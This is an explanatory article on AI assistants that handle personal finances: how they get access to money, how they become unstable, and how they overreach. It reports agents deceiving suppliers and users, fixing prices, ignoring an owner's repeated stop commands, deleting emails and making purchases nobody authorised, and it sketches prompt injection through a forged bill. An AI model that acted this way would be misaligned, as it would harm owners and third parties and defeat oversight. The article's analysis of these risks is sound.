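# AI assistants that manage personal finances, and the risk that they act against their owners

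## How an assistant gets access to its owner's money

A personal AI assistant is a program that carries out tasks for one person, its owner, using the owner's accounts and data. It can answer questions as a chatbot does, but it can also send emails, fill in forms and pay bills. Until recently, such programs were used mainly by software developers, according to *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (Oman Observer, 2026). That changed in 2026, when OpenAI let ChatGPT users connect their bank accounts in May, Meta released an assistant called Muse on 8 September, and OpenAI released its own assistant, Dots, three weeks later.

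An assistant can have two kinds of access to its owner's money. Read-only access lets it see balances and transactions, while write access lets it make payments, transfer money, trade or change account settings. Either kind can harm the owner, because an assistant with write access may spend money the owner wanted to keep, and one with read-only access may still give bad advice that the owner follows.

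### A model, its tools and a loop

An assistant is built around a large language model, a system trained to continue text. The model can only write, so a second program, which engineers call the harness, carries out what it writes. The harness gives the model the owner's request and a list of tools, such as "fetch transactions" or "open web page". The model writes a plan and then a tool call, a short structured line that names one tool and its inputs. The harness runs the call, adds the result to a working record and passes the whole record back to the model, which writes the next call. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or the harness stops to ask the owner something. An NVIDIA guide for developers adds further layers, including a secure runtime in which the harness operates.

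The model receives the owner's request, the bank's data and the text of any web page as text in the same record, and it has to work out which parts are instructions. A spending limit that the owner sets only in the request ("spend no more than $50") holds only as long as the model follows it, but a limit set in the harness or at the bank holds whatever the model writes.

These assistants can work while the owner is away. An owner can give Muse a long task and close the app, and Muse will continue and report back if there is news or a step to approve, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Each of OpenAI's dots runs on its own cloud computer and, when it has no task, does background research through the apps its owner has connected. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* says that a dot has read-only access in this idle mode, so it cannot send messages, change anything in an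 app or control the browser. OpenAI also lets eligible ChatGPT users set up a task that begins whenever a new Gmail message arrives, so someone other than the owner can decide when the software starts work.

### Six routes, from the weakest to the strongest

An assistant gets the least access when the owner pastes a bank statement into the chat and asks about it, without connecting an account. The assistant can read that statement but cannot see later transactions or do anything to the account. To withdraw the access, the owner deletes the conversation and anything the software has saved from it elsewhere. ChatGPT, for instance, can keep details such as a private loan or a savings goal as "financial memories". OpenAI's help page *Finances in ChatGPT* says that owners delete these separately. ChatGPT creates no memories in a temporary chat.

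A live read-only connection usually runs through a data aggregator, a company that connects bank accounts to other software. ChatGPT uses Plaid, which maintains links to more than 12,000 financial institutions. The owner signs in and picks the accounts to share, and the data then sync automatically. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and liabilities but not full account numbers. Through this connection it cannot move money, pay bills, make trades, change account settings or open and close accounts. A separate connection brings in the owner's credit report from the credit bureau Experian. The report includes balances and credit limits reported by lenders, so an owner who has linked only one bank through Plaid may, by adding Experian, also show ChatGPT debts at several other lenders.

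Disconnecting an account is simple but does not erase everything. OpenAI deletes the synced account data within 30 days, and Plaid deletes its data for that connection within the same period. Old conversations, including any balances and habits mentioned in them, remain until the owner deletes them. Financial memories also remain.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024, is a common format that services can use to offer tools to any assistant that supports it. The service runs an MCP server. The assistant requests the server's list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes, and the model can then call those tools in the loop. That list determines what the assistant can see and do through MCP. An assistant with only a "list invoices" tool can view invoices. If the service adds a "pay invoice" tool, the assistant can also pay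 them over the same connection, perhaps without the owner noticing the change. Developers build apps for ChatGPT with MCP, and users can connect servers of their own choosing, as the index of help articles in OpenAI's *ChatGPT* shows.

These connections commonly use OAuth, a login scheme in which the owner signs in at the service itself and the service gives the assistant a token with certain permissions instead of a password. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* describes ChatGPT's business apps this way. OpenAI's guide to permissions in managed workspaces distinguishes three controls: the permissions granted by the outside service, the actions an app makes available, and the rules on when ChatGPT must ask first. A user's saved approval cannot override a limit set by the service. The owner withdraws access by revoking the token. At Dynamoi, a small marketing service with an MCP server, a disconnected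 assistant must repeat the whole OAuth login before it can use any protected tool. While connected, it has the same role permissions as the account that signed in, so an assistant connected by an administrator can do much more than one connected by a junior colleague.

A payment wallet lets an assistant buy things without seeing the card number. OpenAI added one to Dots on 13 November 2026. According to OpenAI's release notes, *Примітки до релізу* (2026), the owner saves a card once. Before each purchase, the owner reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The wallet then supplies a substitute credential at checkout. It is reaching adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States first. Some websites may refuse purchases by agents. Muse pays with a one-time card issued for the purchase by Link, a wallet built by the payments company Stripe.

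OpenAI's earlier shopping feature, Instant Checkout, was announced in late 2025. It made errors and charged merchants a fee that put many of them off, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company retired it in March 2026. In June, OpenAI and Visa announced a broader plan to let people link Visa cards to ChatGPT. Visa describes card tokens that work only for a specific agent and use. Axios reported in *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) that owners would be able to set spending caps, restrict merchants and require approvals. An assistant can use this kind of wallet only to make purchases, not to read a savings balance or empty the account. Removing the card prevents further purchases through the wallet, but a subscription the assistant has already taken out is a contract with the merchant that somebody still has to cancel.

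Credential sharing gives the assistant much more access. The owner gives the assistant a username and password, and the assistant logs in as the owner. It can then see and do anything the owner can on the bank's website, unless the bank blocks it or demands a further check. Makers have worked to hide the password from the model. Meta keeps credentials in secure storage where Muse can use them without seeing them, and plans to support the password manager 1Password. Dots also sign in with saved passwords that the model never sees. This prevents the model from leaking the password but doesn't limit what it does after logging in.

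An assistant can also work in a browser where somebody has already signed in. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, a plugin lets ChatGPT operate the owner's regular Chrome browser, including sites with an open session, and the desktop app's built-in browser has its own sign-in, autofill and password management. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote machine and keeps working when the owner's laptop and phone are off. The technology site Notebookcheck notes that a stolen login cookie can be enough to enter an account without the password or the second factor, and that a cloud browser keeps the session somewhere the owner cannot see. By default, ChatGPT asks before opening each new site in the cloud browser, but the owner can loosen this so that it stops only when an address looks unsafe.

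To withdraw shared credentials, the owner has to end any open sessions at the bank or merchant and then change the password. Deleting the password from the assistant is not enough, because an open session may continue without it.

A cryptocurrency wallet key gives an assistant more power than anything else an owner can hand over. The key is a secret number that lets whoever holds it sign transfers from the wallet. An assistant with the key can see the wallet's balance and history, which are already public on most blockchains, and can send the entire balance to any address in a single transaction. For an ordinary wallet, no bank checks the payment and no company can reverse it. The owner can't revoke the key either, and can only create a new wallet and move the money there before anyone misuses the old key.

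### What the current products connect to

Muse is the product aimed most directly at the general public. It is free for most uses and is available in the United States through its own app, the web or WhatsApp. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as more proactive and longer-running than a typical chatbot. Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its owner, and Meta lists lowering a bill among its uses. The owner chooses which apps to connect and whether Muse may only read email or also send it. A second agent, the Sentinel, checks what Muse sends to the internet. Owners can disconnect a service at any time, review a record of what Muse has done and plans to do, and tell it to forget particular facts.

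At the launch on 29 September, OpenAI offered its personal agents, called dots, to subscribers on its Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, and its Business Premium plan at $20, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The article lists budgeting among the tasks dots can help with. Dots run on the model GPT-6 Astra and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users* reports that owners choose which of those apps a dot can use and set rules for when it may act alone.

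ChatGPT's finance feature began as a preview for Pro subscribers and soon opened to free users in the United States. It has a strict ban on moving money, but the ban applies only to that feature. The same ChatGPT account may also have connected apps that can take actions, a cloud browser and, for some subscribers, a dot with a wallet. The statement that ChatGPT "cannot pay bills" is true of the finance feature, but an owner needs to check the account's other connections before relying on it.

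OpenClaw is open-source software that anyone can download, run on their own computer and connect to a model from the company of their choice. It can reach whatever files, browser sessions and keys its owner gives it access to on that computer. In principle, it can use all six routes to the owner's money, including crypto keys. The owner is responsible for choosing the safeguards, whereas Meta and OpenAI build them into their products.

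### "Lower my monthly bills"

A single request can pass through several of these routes. Suppose an owner has given an assistant a read-only bank connection, access to email, a set of stored logins and a payment wallet, and then types "lower my monthly bills". A plausible run would go like this:

1. The assistant reads several months of transactions and picks out the recurring charges. This is seeing. ChatGPT's finance dashboard already lists subscriptions with their amounts and next charge dates.
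2. It searches the owner's email for renewal notices and signs that the owner still uses each service. This is still seeing, though of much more than money.
3. It recommends dropping a streaming service and finding a cheaper phone plan. With only the finance feature connected, ChatGPT would have to stop here and leave the rest to the owner.
4. It logs in to the streaming service. Nothing has changed yet, but the assistant has gone from read-only to write access, and the next click can have consequences.
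5. It presses "cancel". Seeing has turned into acting.
6. It writes to the phone company to ask for a better price. It is now acting in the owner's name, and if it accepts an offer it may commit the owner to a new contract.
7. It pays a fee for leaving the old plan early. Money has now moved.
8. A month later it reads the transactions again to check that the old charges have stopped, which is seeing once more.

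The read-only limit at the bank does not affect steps 4 to 7, because the cancellation happens at the streaming service and the new contract at the phone company. The bank sees only the later charges. Approval rules that focus on payments can miss the same steps. Meta gives sending an email and making a purchase as examples of sensitive actions for which Muse checks with its owner. A cancellation is neither, but an owner who lost an old discounted rate that way could pay a higher price for years.

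The first step can also go wrong, in ways that are harder to notice. OpenAI warns that a spending breakdown may count transfers, credit card payments, reimbursements or duplicate pending transactions as spending. An assistant that starts from such a breakdown will look for savings in the wrong places.

### What owners hope to gain

Many people are interested in using AI to help with their finances. OpenAI says that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgets, investments and similar matters, but this figure dates from the launch of the finance feature and doesn't measure how many people have connected a bank. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated about 2.8 million downloads of Muse in its first two weeks, though not everyone who downloaded it necessarily gave it a card or a password.

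The benefit of giving an assistant access is hard to establish because neither Meta's launch post nor OpenAI's includes figures for how much money owners have saved. OpenAI cites a satisfied tester who worked out a plan to pay off a mortgage. It also reports results from an internal test of answer quality, graded with the help of more than 50 finance professionals. The feature's default model scored 79 out of 100, and a stronger model scored 82.5.

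OpenAI's post also contains a sample savings plan for a person with a salary of $110,000. The plan is meant to save about $705 a month, but only $30 of that comes from cancelling subscriptions, the part an assistant could most easily do by itself. The rest depends on the owner eating out less, shopping less, driving more cheaply and limiting grocery spending. The projected savings are also too high. The sample owner spent about $1,620 on dining between 1 February and 9 May, or roughly $500 a month, so a cap of $450 would save about $50, not the $200 listed in the plan. The same calculation across all the categories gives a saving of between $235 and $345 a month, a third to a half of the projected total. The plan is an illustration in a product announcement, and nobody's real money was at stake. But an owner who followed its recommendation to transfer $500 a month into savings automatically,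 while keeping exactly to the caps, could well end up short.

### Four ways to lose money

Instability means that, during a task, an assistant departs from its instructions or its own sound earlier behaviour without an outsider causing it. It may repeat a step in a loop, form a false belief or lose an instruction. In the phone example, an unstable assistant might not register that it has already signed up for the cheaper plan, and sign up again.

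An assistant overreaches when it takes a step its owner did not authorise in order to finish a task the owner set. For example, an assistant asked to lower the monthly bills might cancel the home insurance. This may happen without any technical fault, and NVIDIA notes that the abilities that let agents solve problems creatively also help them find paths their instructions did not anticipate. This concern affected OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. One of the company's safety executives said the model "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization", CBS News reported. The model also regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). These findings came from testing and did not involve any owner's bank account. OpenAI's Dots agents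 run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned.

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants text in an email, web page or file, and the assistant mistakes it for an instruction. An assistant that searches the inbox for bills will also open a forged one, which can include a line telling any software that reads it to pay an "overdue balance" at once.

An assistant can give harmful advice without write access, because the owner makes the payment or signs the contract. The advice can be bad because of a simple error, as in the sample savings plan, or because it serves the interests of the company behind the assistant. Newsroom America reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, which would mean that Meta earns money only if the owner buys something. OpenAI is working with the financial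 software company Intuit to let users go from a credit card recommendation to an application without leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI also states that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary (an adviser with a legal duty to put the client's interests first). This gives owners a reason to ask who gets paid when a recommendation leads to a purchase, though it doesn't prove that either product's advice favours spending.

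## How an assistant becomes unstable during a long task

Instability can begin with a small mistake that a person would notice and correct the next day, even if no attacker or company with a stake in the advice is involved. The assistant writes the mistake into its working record, and the model treats it as fact at every later step.

Suppose an assistant has to pay a $140 electricity bill. It sends the payment, checks the account an hour later and does not see it, because the bank has not posted it yet. The assistant records that the payment failed and pays again. The next day the account is down by $280 instead of $140, so the assistant records a suspicious withdrawal and writes to the bank to report fraud. Each step after the first mistaken entry is fairly reasonable, given what the assistant has recorded.

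This example is invented, but tests of long-running agents (models that act through tools, as assistants do) have produced failures that closely resemble it.

### The simulated vending machine

The most detailed account of such failures comes from *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems. The paper describes language models running a simulated vending machine business. Each run began with $500 in cash, and the machine cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to find suppliers, order goods by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the takings. Another model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated how much customers bought.

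A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was net worth, counted as cash plus unsold stock at wholesale price. Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person with no knowledge of the task did the same job through a chat window for five hours.

| | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
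| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

On average, the best model made more than twice as much as the person, but in its worst run it sold nothing. The averages also make the models look more successful than they were, because they include unsold stock. Of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, only one finished with more cash than the $500 it started with. In Sonnet's richest run, the agent kept ordering new goods when it could have restocked the machine from its own storage. That may be tolerable in a shop, but a household needs cash to pay the rent. The human result comes from a single run, so it provides little evidence of how much people would vary, though the participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely.

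Most breakdowns began the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent treated the goods as delivered. It told a second program, which handled the physical work, to stock the machine. The goods were not due until later that day, so the second program returned an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agent looked for another explanation.

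In Sonnet's shortest run, which covered about 18 simulated days, the agent searched for a support team that didn't exist and then announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving the account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. By its own count, it had lost $24 to fees and had $476 left. It then refused to do any more work. The direct loss was small, and the greater harm was that nobody was running the business. A household assistant that stopped in this way could leave bills unpaid for weeks, even if it never made a bad payment.

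Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before an order had arrived, and from then on treated the supplier as a cheat. It emailed him every day, shortened its refund deadline from 30 days to one second, and raised its demand over a $272.50 order to $30,926.50. An o3-mini agent began typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Agents rarely recovered, but one running Gemini 2.0 Flash did. More than 800 messages after declaring that its business had failed, it noticed the date on a delivery email and went back to selling.

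The breakdowns do not seem to result from a full context window (the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once). In most of these runs, the harness gave the model only the last 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of one). If a full window caused the breakdowns, sales should have stopped at around the time it filled up. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after that point, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before it. Across nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the date the window filled and the date sales stopped. Giving GPT-4o mini a larger memory made its results worse.

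This is evidence against the idea that long input alone degrades a model's performance. It doesn't rule out forgetting, because the oldest text drops out every day once the window is full, and an agent that fails 51 days after that may have lost something it needed. Nine averages are also weak evidence of what happened in individual runs.

### Fewer breakdowns, more deception

The models in that test are now old, and their successors do much better on a harder version. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year and scores agents only on the money in the bank. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds, though the agents have better tools for notes and reminders. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind OpenAI's Dots, turned $500 into an average of $15,515 over five runs. According to Andon Labs, the top models use their tools at a steady rate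 all year and show no sign of deteriorating.

The kind of collapse that was common in early 2025 seems to be absent from Astra's five runs. An average can hide a failed run, but the margin around Astra's average is only $1,074. If one of the runs had ended near zero, the margin would have been well over $3,000 by either of the usual calculations. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of the same type, makes the related point that final results show little about why an agent succeeded.

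Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes an interview in which the University of Cambridge ethicist Henry Shevlin said models had gone from a "slightly dreamy, confused state" to a good grasp of their situation. The article also reports that, in a version of the test where several agents compete at one location, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel and sent rivals to expensive suppliers. Months later in the simulation, it denied having done so.

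Ruthless behavior fell and then rose again in later models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that this model gave up most of its predecessors' deceptive tactics, such as lying about having paid refunds, and that it fixed prices less often and earned less. The deceptive tactics came back with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model told a supplier about a nonexistent cheaper quote from a rival, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

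In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed in a simulated vending business. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed reports that Sol finished first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 second with about $7,000. The Vending Times article lists Opus 5 first with $11,182, but that was its score when running alone.

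Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) has the newest results, dated 24 September. It reports average balances of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Opus 5.5. None of the three colluded, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

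The agents stuck to their goal throughout, so this behaviour is not instability as defined here. The goal may explain much of it, because under the instructions for Vending-Bench 2, only the agent's bank balance at the end of the year counts. The victims Andon Labs describes are suppliers, customers and competitors, not the business the agent worked for. The same behaviour could still harm an owner. For example, an assistant told to lower the phone bill might invent a rival offer in an email sent under the owner's name.

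### A shop with real customers

Simulated suppliers and customers are more predictable than real ones. In 2025, for Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees who paid with their own money. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

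The shop lost money. Anthropic gives no total, but the steepest loss came when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than they had cost. Employees also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. Those losses came partly from outside pressure, but Claudius also made mistakes without it. For a time it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that it had made up. It announced a plan to abolish discount codes and was offering them again within days. It also passed up an easy profit. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

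The invented account is the most worrying of these errors for anyone who lets an assistant make payments. When a shop gives out the wrong account details, it fails to receive money, but an assistant that makes the same mistake in a transfer may send its owner's money to a stranger.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius sent a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that the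 date was 1 April and recorded a meeting with security that never took place, in which somebody had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. It went back to normal after adopting this false explanation. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers one way to think about such lapses. A model learns from text by and about every sort of person, and its developers then train it to answer as one character, a helpful assistant. As the model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers found a direction among these numbers that tracks how closely the model is keeping to the assistant character, and they call the model's position along it "somewhat fragile". People can deliberately push a model away from the assistant end, and it can also drift away by itself in certain ordinary conversations.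 Researchers can therefore measure character drift inside a model instead of relying only on impressions from strange transcripts. But the finding concerns conversations, and nobody has shown that such drift caused the events in the shop or has led an assistant to make a bad payment.

The experiment continued with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that losing weeks became rare and the business expanded to include machines in New York and London. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to routine procedures. Claudius now had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and its inventory system always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Claudius also could not pay for purchases itself, so a person had to approve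 them.

Anthropic gave Claudius a second agent, called Seymour Cash, as its boss. Seymour Cash cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic says they shared many blind spots because both ran on the same model. Owners who are offered a second AI agent as a safeguard might consider whether it shares the first one's blind spots.

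Anthropic also let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try to break the system. That agent began with $1,000 and went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. The reporters were working hard to manipulate it, so the case is better evidence about persuasion than about instability.

Andon Labs has since run a test with more at stake, giving an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees, as described in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The rent is $7,500 a month on a three-year lease. By September the shop was losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Many human shopkeepers would also lose money at that rent, so the loss alone is not evidence that Luna became unstable.

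### The instruction that disappeared

A long task can produce more text than the context window holds. Many harnesses handle this with context compaction, in which the model summarizes the older text as the record nears the limit, and the harness replaces that text with the summary. The model no longer sees anything the summary left out. The summary will usually cover what the assistant has done and what remains to be done, so it can omit an instruction given at the start, such as "ask me before you pay anyone," while keeping the task that the instruction was meant to restrain.

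Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, says this happened to her in February 2026. She had connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing without her approval. The agent followed this rule for weeks on a small test inbox, according to TechBriefly (2026). Then she connected it to her main inbox, and it began deleting messages.

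The programmer Simon Willison describes the screenshots Yue posted. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01 and to stop at 6:02, then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and one of its notes included an instruction to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

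Accounts differ on how many emails Yue lost. TechBriefly reported more than 200, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete them. According to Fortune, the researcher Kate Crawford said at a technology conference in Barcelona in March that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. Yue said she watched it "speedrun deleting" her inbox, which supports the claim that emails were deleted but doesn't establish how many.

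She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. Her explanation fits well with the fact that the small inbox had caused no trouble. But she had some doubts about it, because she had earlier tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she might have missed one. CoClaw, an unofficial site about the software, notes that nobody has independently confirmed either her setup or the role of compaction.

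Compaction would explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it kept going after four messages from its owner. A typed "stop" works only if the harness delivers it to the model in time and the model obeys it. An owner who relies on stepping in when something looks wrong needs a way to stop the assistant that doesn't depend on the model, such as ending the program or cutting off its access.

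No money moved in Yue's case, but owners give the same sort of instruction about payments, and sorting through years of transactions will fill an assistant's record just as sorting through a large inbox does.

Compaction also has clear benefits, since a long task might otherwise stop. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, with a harness that used compaction and kept the model's earlier reasoning, and 62.7% with the default harness. But more reasoning can mean more frequent compaction, and so more chances to lose an instruction. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting wrote about five times as much reasoning as at the next setting it tested, and compacted more than twice as often. OpenAI says that its earlier models sometimes lost sight of the original request or of earlier limits, and that Astra keeps track of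 them better. This claim comes from Astra's maker and concerns new messages that arrive during a task, which is a slightly different problem.

### The balance that an agent forgot

A restart can do more damage than compaction because it may leave no summary. The assistant starts again with only what its harness saved to files. If the files include the key to a wallet but no record of what the wallet contains, the assistant can spend money it doesn't know about.

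Something like this seems to have happened to Lobstar Wilde, a crypto trading agent. Its creator, the OpenAI employee Nik Pash, gave it a wallet on 20 February 2026 and told it to turn $50,000 into $1 million, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. The money was in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. The agent also had its own X account. Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR, named after the agent, and the agent's wallet came to hold about 5% of the supply. ForkLog describes these tokens as a gift.

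A user called "treasure David" then asked the agent for 4 SOL to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him all its LOBSTAR tokens. In a post that Coin360 quotes, the agent said it had meant to send a beggar four dollars and had accidentally given away its entire holdings.

The blockchain shows a transfer of about 52.4 million tokens, but their dollar value is less certain. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) puts it at $441,788, while the agent's own post gives a quarter of a million. Whale Alert reports that the recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000. Edge & Node, a company with an interest in software for such agents, says that he sold almost immediately and got that sum before buyers ran out. That $40,000 is the only money anyone reportedly received, and it is about a tenth of Whale Alert's valuation. The tokens Pash lost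 were a windfall, and he probably could not have sold them for $441,788 either.

Memory loss after a crash explains why the agent sent its entire token balance better than the decimal error that observers suspected. The crash ended the agent's session and wiped out its knowledge of the balance, while the wallet files survived. According to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026), the restarted agent then mistook everything in the wallet for a recent purchase. If it had just bought a few dollars' worth of tokens to give away, sending "all of them" would have seemed correct. Observers suspected a decimal error because blockchains store token amounts as long whole numbers that software has to convert. But a misplaced decimal point would multiply the intended amount by a power of ten, and the result would match the entire balance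 only by coincidence.

According to Edge & Node, a published post-mortem attributes the transfer to the crash and rules out a deliberate prompt injection. Blockchain records cannot confirm this, because they show the transfer but not what the agent had in its memory. The price of LOBSTAR rose by about 32% afterwards, and *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* mentions speculation on X that the affair was a publicity stunt. No evidence of a stunt has emerged, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the case as a well-documented accident.

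### Household accounts

None of these cases involved a family's current account, and they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. People heard about Yue's inbox and Lobstar Wilde because the stories were funny and the people involved were well placed to know better. Nobody counted the assistants that worked through large inboxes that week without incident. For the vending tests, the total number of runs is known, but there were only five or six per model, all in an invented business.

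Yue first tried the agent on a small, unimportant inbox, as a careful person would. She got no warning of the problem because the inbox was too small to fill the agent's record. An owner who tries out an assistant on one quiet account, then connects six accounts with ten years of history, is in the same position. An owner learns more from a trial that is as long and as cluttered as the real task.

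In several of the cases, correct information was available outside the agent's record. The vending agents could have checked storage again, and Lobstar Wilde could have compared the wallet's balance with the price of its last purchase. An assistant that reads the live balance and the list of pending payments before each transfer would avoid many, but not all, of these errors. In the electricity example, the assistant checked the bank too early. A rule against paying the same company twice in a week would have worked better, as long as it was in the harness or at the bank, where compaction can't remove it.

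Starting a fresh record for every task would prevent errors from accumulating over months, but it would also make the assistant much less useful. Products therefore save selected facts between sessions, as ChatGPT does with its financial memories. A false entry, such as a loan the owner has already repaid, would affect every new plan until somebody deleted it. Owners can read these entries, and checking them occasionally takes much less time than auditing everything the assistant has done.

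## Payments and actions the owner did not ask for

Even an assistant that keeps accurate records and remembers every instruction can spend money its owner wanted to keep. This can happen through overreach, when the assistant takes an unauthorised step to finish a task the owner set. Typically, the owner sets a broad goal and neither allows nor forbids a particular step. The assistant has the access to take that step and treats it as part of the request.

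Suppose an owner tells an assistant to make sure the credit card bill never goes unpaid. On the due date the current account is $900 short, so the assistant moves $900 out of savings and pays the card. Some owners would be grateful, but others would have been saving that money for a tax bill due the next week. The assistant can't tell from the request which kind of owner it has, so it has to ask or guess.

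*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a test of assistants that write software, traces the problem to users rarely listing what is off limits. The agent has to infer the limits from context, and it can do damage even if it completes the task. In one of the paper's examples, three out of four coding agents destroyed an old settings file. Vague requests seem to make matters worse. *OverAct* (2026) tested seven models and found that they often looked up more information than a request strictly required, and did so much more when the request was less specific. The test measured only what the models read and did not cover spending, but "sort out my finances" leaves even more room for interpretation than most requests for information.

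An assistant overreaches when it carries out a task by making payments or taking actions its owner did not ask for, and it may do so while understanding the task perfectly. An assistant that pays $500 when its owner said $50 has misread the request, and one that takes money for a purpose that serves none of the owner's tasks is pursuing an aim of its own. All three could look the same on a bank statement, as a payment the owner did not expect. To tell them apart, somebody has to compare the owner's request with the assistant's working record. Clearer instructions might prevent overreach, but they would do little to stop an assistant that had its own use for the money.

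### Eggs and a pavlova

The best-documented case involves a small amount of real money. In February 2025, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler was trying out Operator, an early OpenAI agent that worked through its own web browser. He writes in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) that he asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services to compare prices, and Fowler did not think about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

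Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. It then went to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19 while Fowler was away from his computer. The tip, delivery and other charges brought the bill to $31.43. Fowler learned of the purchase from his credit card app. Operator reported it afterwards and gave the total as $19.68.

Operator overreached by making the purchase, because Fowler had asked it only to search. It also misread the total, and Fowler thinks Instacart's checkout screen may have obscured some of the fees. Operator misread another price when he asked it to find a cheaper internet plan. It reported $13 a month, but the website showed "-$13", meaning $13 less than his current plan. That mistake cost him nothing because he checked the browser window before agreeing to anything.

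OpenAI's rules already required Operator to ask before any purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake, and that it was examining why the agent sometimes failed to ask. Enforcement seems to have depended on the model following the rule. Instacart had the card on file and accepted the order like any other.

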